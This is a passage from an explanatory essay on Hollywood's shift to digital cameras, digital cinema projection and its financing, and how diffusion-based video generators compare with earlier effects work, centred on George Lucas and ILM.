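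Before this camera existed, Lucas had told American Cinematographer that "change is inevitable" and that film would go out of use. Blanchard, however, said that because digital cameras are now everywhere, it is easy to think of them as a natural progression, "but it really wasn't". He believes that no studio head would have approved a $100 million film with an untried camera. As a Lucasfilm executive, he has a reason to play up the company's part, but Thorpe, who was on the Sony side, agrees that it took a customer of Lucas's standing to overcome Sony's doubts. Digital cameras would probably have reached Hollywood without Lucas, but a few people's decisions determined when they arrived and what tape format they used.

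### From the lens to the master

Inside the camera, a prism divided the light between three small sensors, one each for red, green and blue. Sony's *HD Camcorder HDW-F900 Operation Manual* (2000) gives their resolution, the number of pixels in the picture, as 1920 across by 1080 down. Bit depth is the number of binary digits that store each colour value of a pixel: 8 bits allow 256 shades of a colour, and 10 bits allow 1,024. Recording three colours at 10 bits, 24 times a second, with nothing left out, would require

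1920 × 1080 × 3 × 10 × 24 = 1,492,992,000 bits a second,

or about 1.49 gigabits. HDCAM tape held far less than that. SMPTE's *Type D-11 Picture Compression and Data Stream Format* (2002), the engineering standard for the format, describes how the recorder reduced the data.

Video separates brightness from colour and stores less of the colour, because the eye is less sensitive to fine colour detail. HDCAM kept 1440 brightness values on each line and 480 values for each of two colour signals, a total of 2,400 values a line, compared with 5,760 in the full picture. The recorder also cut each value from 10 bits to 8. Together, these steps reduced the data to 2,400 × 1080 × 8 × 24 = 497,664,000 bits a second, exactly a third of the full amount.

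Compression removed most of the rest. The recorder divided the picture into small blocks and described each one as a mixture of patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounded the strength of each pattern. Many of the finest patterns were so weak that they rounded to zero and took up almost no space. This cut the rate to about 112 megabits a second, so the tape held roughly one-thirteenth of the original data.

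Lucas also cropped the height of the camera's picture to get a 2.40 to 1 widescreen frame, which left about 800 of the 1080 lines. He used the spare height to move the frame up or down after shooting.

A second machine copied the tape during filming, because the insurers worried that there was no negative. An editor could work with the morning's footage the same afternoon. ILM added the effects, and a colourist prepared one version for digital projectors and another for film. According to Blanchard, lasers took about 45 hours to write each reel onto a negative, and Lucasfilm made seven negatives of every reel. Normally a laboratory copied the camera negative twice before making cinema prints, and each copy lost some quality. Lucasfilm printed directly from the laser-written negatives, so cinemas received sharper prints than the camera's specifications would suggest.

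ILM noticed the missing colour most when it cut actors out of a blue background. At the edge of a pale face, the recorded brightness could change within one pixel, but the colour change took at least two, which left a faint line around hair and other thin objects. In Studio Daily's *Star Wars' John Knoll on Using the Force of Next-Gen High-Def* (2005), Knoll said ILM had got good results but with more work than a film scan required. Brightly coloured objects could also break into bands where they should have faded smoothly to white.

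For *Revenge of the Sith* (2005), Lucas used a newer Sony camera, the HDC-F950, with a new tape format, HDCAM SR, which recorded red, green and blue for every pixel at 10 bits. Studio Daily gives the format's data rate as 440 megabits a second, which is the rate at 30 frames a second. ITU's *High-definition television (HDTV) digital recording formats* (2007) lists 369 megabits a second at 25 frames, or about 354 at 24.

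| | No reduction | HDCAM (2002 film) | HDCAM SR (2005 film) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values on each line | 1920 for each of three colours | 1440 for brightness, 480 for each of two colour signals | 1920 for each of three colours |
| Bits for each value | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Megabits a second at 24 frames | 1,493 | 112 | about 354 |
| Share of the full data | 100% | 7.5% | about 24% |

The resolution stayed at 1920 by 1080, but with three times as much data, Knoll's team could brighten a shot, raise its contrast or enlarge part of it with less damage to the image. They could also separate actors from blue screens more easily.

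### What Lucas saved

Lucas said in 2000 that he had spent about $15,000 on tape and that film stock and processing would have cost about $2.5 million, according to Studio Briefing's *Lucas Says Digital Movies Will Arrive Faster Than Believed* (2000). McCallum's figures, quoted in HowStuffWorks' *How Digital Cinema Works*, were $16,000 for 220 hours of tape and about $1.8 million for the same amount of film. The tape figures are credible, since *Shooting 'Star Wars,' Bit by Bit* (Taub, 2002) reported that a 50-minute cassette cost $65, which puts 220 hours at about $17,000. The film estimates differ by about $700,000, perhaps because neither man had actually bought the film.

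Digital shooting also saved time. McCallum told Putman (2001), in *Rick McCallum Pushes for a Digital Revolution*, that a crew with two film cameras reloads them about 20 times a day and loses three to five minutes each time, whereas he changed tapes twice a day. Over 60 twelve-hour days, the film reloads would take between five and eight days, which fits Taub's report that video cut seven days from a 60-day shoot.

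McCallum said in the Los Angeles Times article *Filming Without the Film* that Lucas saved at least $3 million in total on a film that cost $100 million, or at least 3 per cent. In 1993 Lucas had spoken of cutting costs by as much as 90 per cent. He told American Cinematographer in 2002 that he had saved "millions and millions", which is true but leaves out the size of the budget. Most of the money went on things that a different camera does not make cheaper, such as actors, sets, travel and about 2,000 effects shots. ILM also had to build a new system for filming miniatures and rewrite some of its blue-screen software, and McCallum did not say whether he had deducted any of these expenses.

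Film stock takes a larger share of a small production's budget, so the saving could matter more. A producer of the television series *The Education of Max Bickford* told the Los Angeles Times that high-definition video saved as much as $25,000 an episode. But when the director Chris Coppola shot a $600,000 independent film in the Mojave Desert, dust and heat ruined two Sony cameras, and he blamed the equipment for taking him far over budget. Lucas and McCallum reported no breakdowns, even in Tunisia, but they had taken spare cameras and ILM's chief engineer, Fred Meyers, which Coppola's budget could hardly have covered.

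### The argument over the picture

Lucas claimed in 2000 that his pictures were "technically indistinguishable from film". Thorpe, whose company made the camera, was more careful in an interview that year with the journalist William Kallay. He thought the camera equalled a 35-millimetre print, stressing the word "print" because much of the negative's detail is lost in copying. He also admitted that film still handled the brightest parts of a picture better.

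Cinematographers had other practical complaints. The camera's small sensors kept more of a scene in focus than 35-millimetre film did. Meyers told *American Cinematographer* that he estimated the depth of field at two to two and a half times that of film. Cinematographers often blur the background to draw attention to a face, but with this camera the wall behind an actor could be as sharp as the actor. Meyers's crew sometimes focused on a point in front of the actor to soften the background. The picture was also clear enough to show brush marks in the make-up. When Lucas turned the camera to follow somebody running across the frame, the movement looked jerky, so he avoided such shots. Michael Mayers, who photographed *Max Bickford*, found the image so harsh that he stretched kitchen wrap over the lens.

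Roger Deakins, the cinematographer of *A Beautiful Mind*, objected to the digital way of working as well. He told the Los Angeles Times that film had some of the mystery of a magic lantern, because nobody knows what the camera has caught until the laboratory develops the film, while digital shooting was "all very businesslike". The director Robert Rodriguez considered that uncertainty guesswork and was glad to be rid of it. Emmanuel Lubezki had spent 20 years learning to use a film camera, and admitted that he had been afraid of competing with people who knew digital cameras better. He took classes, shot parts of *Ali* (2001) digitally, and concluded that the result was different from film but neither better nor worse.

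In Post's *Lucasfilm declares war*, McCallum compared the cameramen's resistance to that of film editors who had once been hostile to the Avid. The comparison may be fair to people who were simply afraid of change, but some objectors complained about highlights and focus, problems that Sony's and ILM's own engineers acknowledged. Sony used film-makers' criticisms in designing its next cameras.

Before the film's release, Lucas invited a group of directors to a two-day conference, where Oliver Stone told him that he would be remembered as "the man who killed cinema". Lucas responded by showing them clips from *Monsters, Inc.*, first from a digital projector and then from a print that had spent four weeks in a cinema. The worn print was blurred and unsteady, and the room fell silent. A few days later, Stone telephoned ILM to ask where he could get some high-definition cameras. But *Monsters,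 Inc.* is computer-animated and was not shot with a camera, so the demonstration supported digital projectors and had no bearing on how to shoot actors.

### Masters that cannot be scanned again

"Digital production today is the worst it will ever be," Blanchard told Taub in 2002. He meant it as a promise, but it also describes a drawback of going first, because a film's picture quality is limited by the equipment used to shoot it. Later machines cannot recover the detail that the HDCAM recorder discarded. Software can enlarge the picture for a higher-resolution screen, but it must estimate the added pixels from the ones around them.

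A film negative may hold detail that an early scanner missed, so its owner can scan it again when scanners improve. Definition's *Compression Schemes* gives the size of a "4K" scan of a full 35-millimetre frame as 4096 by 3112 pixels, or nearly 13 million. The cropped frame of *Attack of the Clones* has about 1.5 million. The gap in detail is smaller than these figures suggest, because many of the scan's pixels record only film grain. *Revenge of the Sith* has better colour than *Attack of the Clones* but the same limit on resolution.

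Shooting on film would have solved only part of the resolution problem. Lucasfilm can scan the negative of *The Phantom Menace* again, but a new scan improves only what the camera filmed. The computer-generated parts of a shot stay at the resolution ILM gave them unless someone renders and composites them again. According to the journalist Barbara Robertson, all but 161 shots in *Attack of the Clones* contain visual effects, so a film negative would have preserved very few of the film's shots in finished form. The greatest loss of detail from shooting digitally is in the actors' faces and the built sets, which nobody can film again.

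### "It's not a technology, it's an idea"

Lucas told A Rabbit's Foot that cinema is an idea and not a technology. He had made the same argument in 2002, when he told American Cinematographer that cinematography "is not about technology; it's about art", and that what matters is taste, craft, lighting and composition.

The filming of the prequels supports him. Meyers set up *Attack of the Clones* to work like a film shoot and hid the recording equipment away from the set. Panavision adapted its accessories to the new camera so the assistants who loaded and focused it could work as usual. McCallum added one video engineer and needed one fewer loader. The camera still recorded actors performing under lights for a director and a cinematographer. Anyone who accepted *The Phantom Menace* as cinema had little reason to reject its sequel because it was recorded on tape.

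More changed after the shooting. Lucas described the move to digital as a shift from "a photographic medium to a painterly medium". If he liked one actor in the first take and the other in the fourth, ILM joined the two halves into a single shot. In one scene, Samuel L. Jackson walks down a curving corridor to meet Yoda. Jackson was filmed walking along a blue backdrop, and ILM made the building and Yoda on computers. For another scene, ILM took a shot from *The Phantom Menace*, erased the characters and put new ones into the old set. Lucas defines cinema as the moving image, so all of this still counts, but so would a film made without actors, sets or a camera. His definition can be used to argue that work made with a new tool is still cinema, but not to judge how much of the old work the tool leaves in place.

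Thorpe told Kallay in 2000 that a producer could use the same camera with a traditional crew or cut costs by employing fewer people, and warned that producers who cut their crews might have trouble with the unions. On the prequels, that choice was largely Lucas's.

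## How cinemas changed from film to digital projection

Lucas could choose the cameras for his own films, but he needed thousands of cinema owners to buy digital projectors. Projection is therefore a better test than the prequels of his claim that nobody can do anything about a new technology. The owners eventually converted, but years later than he had predicted and on terms that the big studios and the largest cinema chains had negotiated.

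### From print to file

A 35-millimetre print reached the cinema on several reels. In the older method, a projectionist alternated them between two projectors, switching every 15 to 18 minutes. From the 1970s, multiplex staff spliced the reels together and laid the whole film, about two miles long, on a flat disc called a platter. The film historian Bordwell, writing while cinemas were converting to digital, explains in *Pandora's Digital Box* (2012) that one or two people could then look after many screens.

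A digital projector uses a chip in place of film. In Texas Instruments' design, the chip has a microscopic mirror for each pixel, which flips towards or away from the lens thousands of times a second. The longer a mirror points at the lens during a frame, the brighter its pixel looks. Cinema models use three chips to handle the colours. Sony's rival system controls the light with liquid crystals.

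The film arrives as a Digital Cinema Package, a set of compressed and encrypted files on a hard drive about the size of a paperback. A widescreen frame at the usual 2K resolution has 2048 by 858 pixels. With three colours at 12 bits each and 24 frames a second, a two-hour film would fill about 1,370 gigabytes. Compression reduces this to roughly 50 to 300 gigabytes.

An operator copies the files to a server, the computer that feeds the projector. The files stay locked until the manager loads a key, which the distributor's agent sends separately, usually by email. The key works on only one combination of server and projector, and only for a set period. The operator then drags the film, the trailers and the cues for the house lights into a playlist. The server keeps a log of everything it plays.

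That log and key shifted control of screenings from projectionists to distributors. A projectionist with a print could run it after closing time, to check it or to entertain friends. With a file, the distributor decides which machine can play the film and between which dates, and in many cinemas it can read the log afterwards.

### What Lucas forecast and what happened

On 18 June 1999 four cinemas, two in the Los Angeles area and two in New Jersey, began four weeks of digital screenings of *The Phantom Menace*, according to Widescreen Review (1999). Two used prototypes of the Texas Instruments projector, and two used a system from Hughes-JVC that soon dropped out of the market. The film took up 360 gigabytes on 20 hard drives. Technicians had run both types of projector beside a film print and adjusted the pictures until they matched as closely as possible.

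Lucas expected other cinemas to follow quickly. Bordwell writes that Lucas hoped to open *Attack of the Clones* on 2,000 American digital screens in 2002. According to an Associated Press report from the week of the release, Germain's *George Lucas new hope for digital cinema falls short* (2002), he hoped for 500. The film opened on 63 by Bordwell's count, while The Digital Bits' *Across the Stars* (2022) lists 55 digital bookings in North America.

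In March 2001 Lucas announced that cinemas without digital projectors by 2005 would not be able to show *Episode III: Revenge of the Sith*, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *You ought to be in pixels*. The same year he predicted that thousands of cinemas would show it digitally, according to a USA Today article that the website Mad Cornish Projectionist reposted. His producer, Rick McCallum, told Post in 2002 that he hoped 5,000 American screens would be digital by 2005. When the film opened in May 2005, fewer than 100 could show it digitally. Lucas did not carry out his threat, and most audiences saw the film on ordinary prints.

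The table gives the number of digital screens. The figures for 2000 and 2005 are Bordwell's, and those for June 2002 come from Screen Daily. The rest come from the studios' trade body, the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA). Its *2012 Theatrical Market Statistics Report* (2014) covers 2008 to 2011, and its *2016 Theatrical Market Statistics Report* (2017) covers the later years.

| Date | US and Canada | World |
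|---|---|---|
| End of 2000 | – | 30 |
| June 2002 | 70 | 116 |
| End of 2005 | about 330 | 848 |
| 2008 | 5,659 | 8,792 |
| 2009 | 7,736 | 16,382 |
| 2010 | 15,483 | 35,062 |
| 2011 | 27,469 | 63,825 |
| 2012 | 35,975 | 89,342 |
| 2013 | 39,757 | 111,329 |
| 2014 | 41,518 | 127,466 |
| 2015 | 42,552 | 141,050 |
| 2016 | 42,659 | 155,069 |

The number of digital screens reached McCallum's figure of 5,000 by the end of 2008, three years late. By 2016, only 872 of the 43,531 screens in the United States and Canada still used film alone, and 95 per cent of the world's screens were digital.

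Analysts with no film to promote also misjudged the timing. In 2002, Screen Digest forecast 10,000 digital screens worldwide by 2005 and a complete change to digital within 20 years, according to Screen Daily. The first forecast was about twelve times too high, and the technology would have looked like a failure if judged by its progress in 2005. The second was, if anything, too cautious, because nearly all the conversion took place in a few years around 2011.

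### Why cinema owners waited

Price was the main obstacle. In 2001 a digital system cost $130,000 and was expected to last two to four years, while a film projector cost $30,000 and would run for decades, according to The Christian Science Monitor. That works out to at least $32,500 a year for the digital system, compared with $1,500 a year for a film projector that lasted 20 years.

Most of the benefit of digital projection went to the studios, which would no longer have to print and ship thousands of heavy reels. Cinema owners would sell the same tickets as before. "This is being driven by the cost savings to the studios," Richard Segal, the head of Britain's largest cinema chain, told a trade conference in June 2002. He added that, until all sides agreed on an economic model, "digital cinema is not inevitable". Screen Daily, which quoted him, also reported Screen Digest's estimate that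 equipping 120,000 screens would cost $10 billion and take ten years to recoup.

Cinema owners had other reasons to be cautious. John Fithian, who led the National Association of Theatre Owners, said, "I don't put projectors in just for Star Wars." More than a dozen major American chains had filed for bankruptcy protection in the early 2000s after building too many multiplexes. In the 1990s, the industry had introduced three competing digital sound systems and left cinemas to pay for them.

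Lucas saw this as simply resistance to change. He told Germain that the industry had snubbed talking pictures in the same way until *The Jazz Singer* became a hit, and that new technologies "are fought and fought and fought until finally, they can't fight anymore". In 2005, The Christian Science Monitor's *Will 'Star Wars' reverse declining cinema attendance?* reported that he called digital projection, 3D and giant IMAX screens inevitable. But digital projection was less likely than sound to sell extra tickets, since people queued to hear Al Jolson but few would make a special trip to see a film without scratches.

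Lucas also complained in 2005 that the industry was still "arguing among themselves about nothing". The disagreement was over reliability, picture quality, security and money, and the doubters had a good case on the first two. The early projectors broke down far more often than film projectors, which annoyed Fox, the distributor of Lucas's films. In July 2002 the newsletter Variety Deal Memo, which Bordwell quotes on his website, judged that the machines in those 116 cinemas were rapidly becoming obsolete. An owner who had followed Lucas's advice that spring would have paid up to $150,000 for a projector below the minimum standard that the studios set three years later.

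### The studios write a specification

In spring 2002 the major studios set up a joint company, Digital Cinema Initiatives, to agree on a common design. They were worried about piracy and about the possibility that an outside firm might install the projectors and then charge them for access to the screens. A Disney executive called such a firm a "parasitic entity". Digital Cinema Initiatives spent three and a half years and $8.4 million on its specification, which it published in July 2005.

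The document required at least 2K resolution and 12 bits for each colour value, up from 8 in the early projectors. It specified a form of compression that let a projector extract either a 2K picture or a sharper 4K one from the same package. It left much of the engineering detail to manufacturers and to the engineers' society, SMPTE. Directors and cinematographers had doubted that cinemas would show their work properly, and Bordwell thinks the studios set high standards partly to satisfy them.

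Cinema owners had less success with their own objections, and the studios conceded little. In December 2003 the presidents of the American and European owners' associations wrote to ask who would control the security equipment and when, if ever, it should be allowed to stop a show. Disputes over security and payment added about 18 months to the project. According to Cinepedia, an online guide to digital cinema, nobody has ever reported a digital theft from a projection booth. The security equipment may have prevented this, but pirates also had easier sources, such as camcorders in the auditorium and employees of post-production companies.

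A common specification meant that any approved projector could play any studio's film. It did nothing to help an owner pay for one.

### Who paid for the projectors

The solution was the virtual print fee, which the distributor paid each time a cinema booked a film, instead of paying for a print. The fee went to a company known as an integrator, which bought the projector, installed it and lent it to the cinema. The cinema also contributed, and it owned the projector once the debt was paid off.

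Bordwell gives a price of $70,000 to $100,000 for a projector built after the specification, a typical fee of $800, and $1,500 or more for a print. Suppose that a projector costs $80,000 and that its screen shows 20 new films a year. The fees come to

20 × $800 = $16,000 a year,

and they cover the price in five years. Over that time the distributors would have spent 100 × $1,500 = $150,000 on prints. They pay $80,000 in fees instead and keep $70,000, less the small cost of the hard drives. From the sixth year they pay no fee and save almost the full $30,000 a year. On a single film that opens on 4,000 screens, the prints would have cost $6 million and the fees come to $3.2 million.

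The cinema benefits less. At the end it owns a five-year-old projector and must buy the next one itself. It may also have to pay for maintenance, which owners at first expected to cost up to $10,000 a year for each screen. The benefit also depends heavily on how many films each screen shows. A screen that shows only eight a year earns $6,400 in fees and would need twelve and a half years to cover the same projector, so the scheme suited a multiplex much better than a small-town cinema that kept each film for weeks.

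The fee also came with conditions. Most of the contracts were confidential, but Bordwell learned that some required a cinema to convert every screen, and that others apparently barred cinemas from renting a print when a digital version existed. Small distributors had to pay the fee too if they wanted their films on a subsidised projector. The studios' hold on cinemas became stronger, although Lucas had imagined that digital projection would let a young film-maker take a home-made film to the local multiplex and ask for a booking.

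Other countries funded the same machines on different terms. France passed a law, in force from late 2010, that required distributors to help pay for the conversion and banned any link between their payments and a cinema's choice of films, according to the Council of Europe's *The European Digital Cinema Report* (2012). Norway, where most cinemas were publicly owned, used public money and in 2011 became the first country to convert all its screens.

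### From 3D to an ultimatum

The three largest American chains, Regal, AMC and Cinemark, negotiated as a group and agreed on a scale of fees with the studios in September 2008, as the financial crisis shut off bank lending. They secured $660 million in March 2010 to equip 14,000 screens, or about $47,000 a screen.

By then cinema owners also had a reason to want digital projectors. In March 2005 Lucas, James Cameron and other directors had gone to the owners' convention in Las Vegas to promote 3D, which needed digital projection and for which audiences would pay a few dollars more. Lucas said he hoped to have *Star Wars* ready in 3D by 2007, but he didn't begin releasing the series in 3D until 2012. Cameron's *Avatar* came out in December 2009 and took more money than any film before it. The following year, according to the MPAA, the United States and Canada gained 7,747 digital screens and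 4,957 digital 3D screens, so 3D accounted for nearly two-thirds of the growth.

In 2012 it accounted for only about one-seventh. The later converts were responding to the threat of losing film prints. Fithian, who in 2002 had seen no case for changing the whole system, warned owners in March 2011 that prints might be unavailable by the end of 2013, and that anyone who did not convert soon was deciding to leave the business. Fox told cinemas that it would stop supplying prints. Many of the fee schemes were due to close to new members during 2012. Lucas's "nothing you can do about it" was now close to the truth for the owner of a small cinema, but only because the distributors had decided to stop supplying prints for projectors that still worked.

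### Projectionists, laboratories and small cinemas

The United States had 10,290 projectionists in May 2004, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2004*. In May 2011, when most of the conversion to digital was still to come, there were 8,890, according to the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*. A more recent Bureau estimate is 2,610, a fall of 71 per cent since 2011. *Motion Picture Projectionists*, an Arizona State University careers page, puts the number for 2025 at about 2,050, though that figure may be based on a different counting method.

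Some of those jobs would have gone anyway, because cinemas now employ fewer people overall. But total cinema employment fell by 17 per cent over the decade to early 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026), far less than the fall in projectionists' jobs. Projectionists were already in a weak position before digital projection arrived. Platters had taken much of the skill out of the work, and half of all projectionists earned $8.32 an hour or less in 2004. The largest cinema chain in Madison, Wisconsin, converted to digital in 2011 and dismissed its projectionists just before Labor Day.

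Film laboratories lost most of their work at the same time. Film runs through a projector at 90 feet a minute, so a two-hour print is 10,800 feet long, and a release on 4,000 screens used about 43 million feet. The 220 hours of material that Lucas recorded for *Attack of the Clones* would have needed only 1.2 million feet of camera film. Laboratories and film manufacturers had depended on prints, and directors who still shot on film could not use enough of it to make up for the loss. Fujifilm stopped making camera and print film for cinema in 2013, and Deluxe closed its Hollywood laboratory the next year.

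The effect of digital conversion on small cinemas is harder to separate from their other problems. The MPAA counted 42,803 screens in the United States and Canada in 2012 and, in a later report, 43,531 in 2016, although Bordwell had expected thousands to close because their owners could not afford to convert. These totals would not show closures if new multiplexes replaced old single-screen cinemas. Between 2007 and early 2012, larger American cinemas gained about 2,000 screens and smaller ones lost about as many. But more than 1,400 small cinemas had already closed between 2000 and 2002, when hardly any cinemas had digital projectors.

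Robert "Duke" Goetz, whose family had shown films in Monroe, Wisconsin, since 1915, bought three digital projectors in December 2011. He had not paid himself since August 2010, and thought local sports events were his main competition. He liked the brighter edges of the digital picture and would have converted ten years earlier if he could have afforded it. He told Bordwell that he was still taking a risk, but that he would go out of business without digital.

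### How film stayed in production

Photographic film survived mainly for shooting movies. A director can still shoot on film, have a laboratory develop and scan the negative, and send cinemas a digital file. This requires a manufacturer to keep making film. After Fujifilm withdrew, Kodak was the only large one left, and its factory had been built for a market that had mostly disappeared.

In 2014 a group of directors including Quentin Tarantino, Christopher Nolan, J. J. Abrams and Judd Apatow lobbied the studios to keep Kodak producing film. In February 2015 Kodak announced supply agreements with all six major studios. The studios were in effect paying to keep film available, since they could not know how many future directors would want it.

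Some directors still shoot on film. Ryan Coogler used it for *Sinners* (2025), as did Paul Thomas Anderson for *One Battle After Another* (2025), and both films also played from prints in a small number of cinemas. Nolan shot *The Odyssey*, released in July 2026, entirely with IMAX film cameras. All three were expensive productions by unusually influential directors, and most of their audiences saw a digital copy. Film has survived as a specialist option, although Lucas said it would go out of use. Its defenders in 2002 wanted it to keep a larger role.

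### Was it a "false revolution"?

While Lucas was still waiting for cinemas to install digital projectors, the film scholar John Belton argued in *Digital Cinema: A False Revolution* (2002) that the home-entertainment market and corporate interests were driving the change, and that nobody was trying to transform the experience of going to the cinema. Unlike sound, he argued, digital projection gave audiences nothing new, since at best it matched a good 35-millimetre print. Several leading cinematographers were just as sceptical, and Salon's *Film's not dead, damn it!* (2003) concluded from interviews with them that Lucas's revolution was mostly marketing.

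Belton was largely right about audiences. Bordwell, writing ten years later, thought that most people at a multiplex would not know that film prints had gone. The one obvious novelty, 3D, faded, and its share of ticket revenue in the United States and Canada fell from 21 per cent in 2010 to 14 per cent in 2016, according to the MPAA. Belton was also right to look for a financial motive, although savings on prints and fear of piracy seem to have mattered more to the conversion of cinemas than home entertainment did. His phrase fits the industry less well, because the change removed most of a trade, cut off the laboratories' main business and gave distributors the key to every showing.

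*Das digitale Kino*, the German version of Belton's essay, borrows three terms from the historian Douglas Gomery: invention, innovation (making and marketing the product) and diffusion (its adoption across the industry). Belton points out that inventors had made sound films before 1900, but the industry did not adopt them until the late 1920s. The distinction is useful for thinking about inevitability because the date a technology first works is the earliest the industry could adopt it, but is a poor guide to when it will.

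Digital files could replace film prints without driving audiences away, and copies were so cheap that distributors had a permanent reason to want the change. Most cinemas would probably have stopped running prints by now in any case, but the terms of the change were open to bargaining. Cinema owners held out until the studios helped to pay, and by then the picture had improved. The studios used their control of the films to keep the decryption keys and set the conditions, except where a government such as France's intervened. A few famous directors kept film stock in production. Each of these groups had something that the others needed, but the projectionists, whose union had once been among the strongest in the business, no longer did.

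## How generative video differs from earlier digital tools

Most of the digital tools Lucas promoted handled pictures that came from somewhere else. EditDroid put filmed shots in order, the Sony cameras recorded actors, and the projectors showed what was in the file. Computer animation came closer to making pictures from scratch, but somebody still had to build and pose each dinosaur. A video generator can produce the whole picture from a sentence. This is the main difficulty for the continuity claim, and how serious it is depends on how the generator works and how a film-maker uses it.

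### How noise becomes a clip

Most video generators are diffusion models trained on huge collections of captioned clips. During training, software adds random noise to a clip, like the snow on an untuned television, and a neural network estimates that noise. The network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, which training gradually changes to reduce its errors.

A standard equation for adding the noise is

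xₜ = √kₜ · x₀ + √(1 − kₜ) · ε

Here x₀ is the original clip, written as a list of numbers, and ε (epsilon) is an equally long list of random numbers. The letter t marks how far the noising has gone, and xₜ is the noisy clip at that point. As t rises, kₜ (usually written ᾱₜ in research papers) falls from 1, where the clip is untouched, towards 0, where only noise is left. The square roots keep the spread of the numbers about the same at every stage.

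Suppose one value in the clip is 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, k is 0.64, and the random number is −1. The noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2. The network receives this value with the rest of the noisy clip, the caption and t, and has to estimate the random number. If it estimates −0.9, the original value works out as (−0.2 + 0.54) ÷ 0.8 = 0.425 instead of 0.5. The software squares the error in the noise (0.1² = 0.01), averages the squares over the whole clip, and adjusts the network to reduce that average. It repeats this for vast numbers of clips at different levels of noise.

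To make a new clip, the software starts from pure noise, with no original clip beneath it. The network estimates the noise and the software removes part of it, often repeating these steps dozens of times. The layout of the scene emerges first and the fine texture last. The network usually works on many frames together, which helps keep a character's face consistent. A 20-second clip at 1920 by 1080 pixels and 24 frames a second contains nearly 3 billion colour values, so most systems compress clips first and add and remove noise in the compressed version. Even then, each attempt takes a lot of computing.

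The user's prompt takes the place of the caption. In a common method, the network makes two estimates at every step, one with the prompt and one without, and the software exaggerates the difference:

estimate used = estimate without + w × (estimate with − estimate without)

If the software estimates a value as 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, and w is 5, it uses 0.2 + 5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.7. A larger w makes the clip follow the prompt more closely but reduces variety, and if w is too large, the picture looks unnatural.

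The noising equation resembles the compositing formula, which also adds two pictures in chosen proportions. In some newer models the proportions are k and 1 − k, which makes the two formulas identical, with noise as the background. But a compositor calculates the mixture from two known pictures, while a generator starts with the mixture and must estimate one of the pictures. Many different clips could have produced the same noisy mixture. The clip that the generator produces depends on the prompt, the particular noise and what the network learned from its training clips.

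### One shot made in two ways

In *Attack of the Clones*, Samuel L. Jackson walked along a blue backdrop, and ILM added a curving corridor around him and a computer-generated Yoda. A video generator could attempt a similar shot from one sentence describing a robed man walking down a curved corridor to meet a small green alien. That sentence leaves out the man's pace, the camera height, the wall colour and almost everything else on screen.

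| | Digital compositing | Generation from a text prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The walk | Jackson performs it, and Lucas chooses a take | The model supplies it |
| The corridor | Artists design, build and light it | The model supplies whatever the prompt leaves out |
| The join between actor and set | An artist adjusts the alpha at the edges | There are no separate layers to join |
| Moving one pillar | An artist moves it and leaves Jackson alone | The user generates the clip again, or marks an area to replace |
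| Making the shot again | The same files give the same picture | The user needs the same model, settings, prompt and starting noise |

The fourth row matters most in daily work. With a plain text prompt, changing "grey pillar" to "white pillar" may also change the man's walk, even with the same starting noise.

Few professionals would rely on text alone. OpenAI's *Sora System Card*, published in December 2024 with the first public release of its generator, lists images and existing videos as possible inputs and describes tools for extending that material by remixing and blending it. A director could film Jackson as before, generate only the corridor, and have a compositor combine the two. The corridor would then be one more layer, and the claim that generative video continues earlier digital methods would be hard to fault. That claim is much weaker when the model also generates the actor,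 because nobody has performed the walk.

### ILM's case for continuity

At the TED conference in Vancouver in April 2025, Rob Bredow of Lucasfilm argued for continuity between AI and earlier digital tools. He opened with press headlines about AI and film jobs, including one about DreamWorks co-founder Jeffrey Katzenberg's forecast that animated films would need far fewer workers, according to Good Good Good's *Lucasfilm on AI*. He then reviewed 50 years of ILM's history. Besides the computer dinosaurs, Bredow (2025), in *Star Wars changed visual effects*, described *The Mandalorian*, where actors performed in front of a wall of LED screens showing the scenery. Some of the walking machines on those screens were stop-motion puppets animated at Phil Tippett's studio. He argued that new techniques work best when they are mixed with old ones and when artists and engineers develop them together.

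His best example from AI was *Indiana Jones and the Dial of Destiny* (2023), in which Harrison Ford, then about 80, had to look decades younger for the opening 20 minutes. Ford acted the scenes on set. With his permission, ILM's artists tuned generative models on his earlier performances as Indiana Jones. They also built a conventional computer-graphics version of his head. The AI was very good at reproducing his likeness and the subtleties of his acting but worse at fine detail and control, so the artists blended the two versions. ILM had already been adopting machine learning for some time. Fortune (2022) reported Bredow as saying that it had completely changed the company's workflow, including a job that used to occupy ten artists for six weeks.

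The Ford sequence supports Lucas well. A real actor determined the performance, the artists could correct the face by familiar methods, and ILM held the rights to the material it used to tune the models. Like the dinosaur input device, the sequence depended on experienced people. But Bredow chose an unusually favourable case, because few actors have decades of footage of themselves in the same role and few productions can afford to create the same face twice.

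Bredow then showed *Star Wars: Field Guide*, a two-minute film that one ILM artist, Landis Fields, had made in two weeks with generative tools. It depicts what a robot probe might see on an unexplored planet, mostly animals, including a peacock with a snail's shell, a bear with a tiger's stripes, a blue lion, and walruses with octopus tentacles.

The film got a poor reception outside the hall. 404 Media's *Star Wars Shows the Future of AI Special Effects and It Sucks* called it "creature design mad libs", after the game in which players fill the blanks in a story with random words, and contrasted it with the creatures people designed for the original films. PC Gamer's *Lucasfilm declares creative bankruptcy with an AI-generated Star Wars film* found no glaring errors in the images but nothing alien either, and asked why anyone should care about a creature that nobody had bothered to make.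 PetaPixel's *People React in Horror to Lucasfilm’s AI-Generated ‘Star Wars’ Animals* (2025) collected comments, including one that a 14-year-old could have done it on a phone. Even Film Stories' *Star Wars*, which expected AI to become a normal part of effects work and accepted that it could be used ethically, found the demonstration "decidedly flat".

Bredow had told the audience that *Field Guide* was a test and the animals were not final designs. He compared it to a mood board, the collection of pictures designers pin up at the start of a project, except that this one moved. By that standard, some of the criticism was unfair. But he had also introduced it as what happens when talented artists get the latest tools, which invited people to judge the result. The animals look like what one would expect from a network trained on pictures of real ones, but Fields may have asked for hybrids,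 so the short doesn't show whether the software or the instructions were at fault.

Bredow agreed with part of the criticism. He told the TED audience that text prompts alone were not a great way to make a movie, and wrote afterwards that he had shown the test partly to push technology companies towards better tools for artists. He also said that a real production would need a full team, including a character designer and a cinematographer. His argument for continuity with earlier digital changes, unlike Lucas's, therefore depends on companies building tools that artists can control and getting the performers' permission.

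### Is the work still in human hands?

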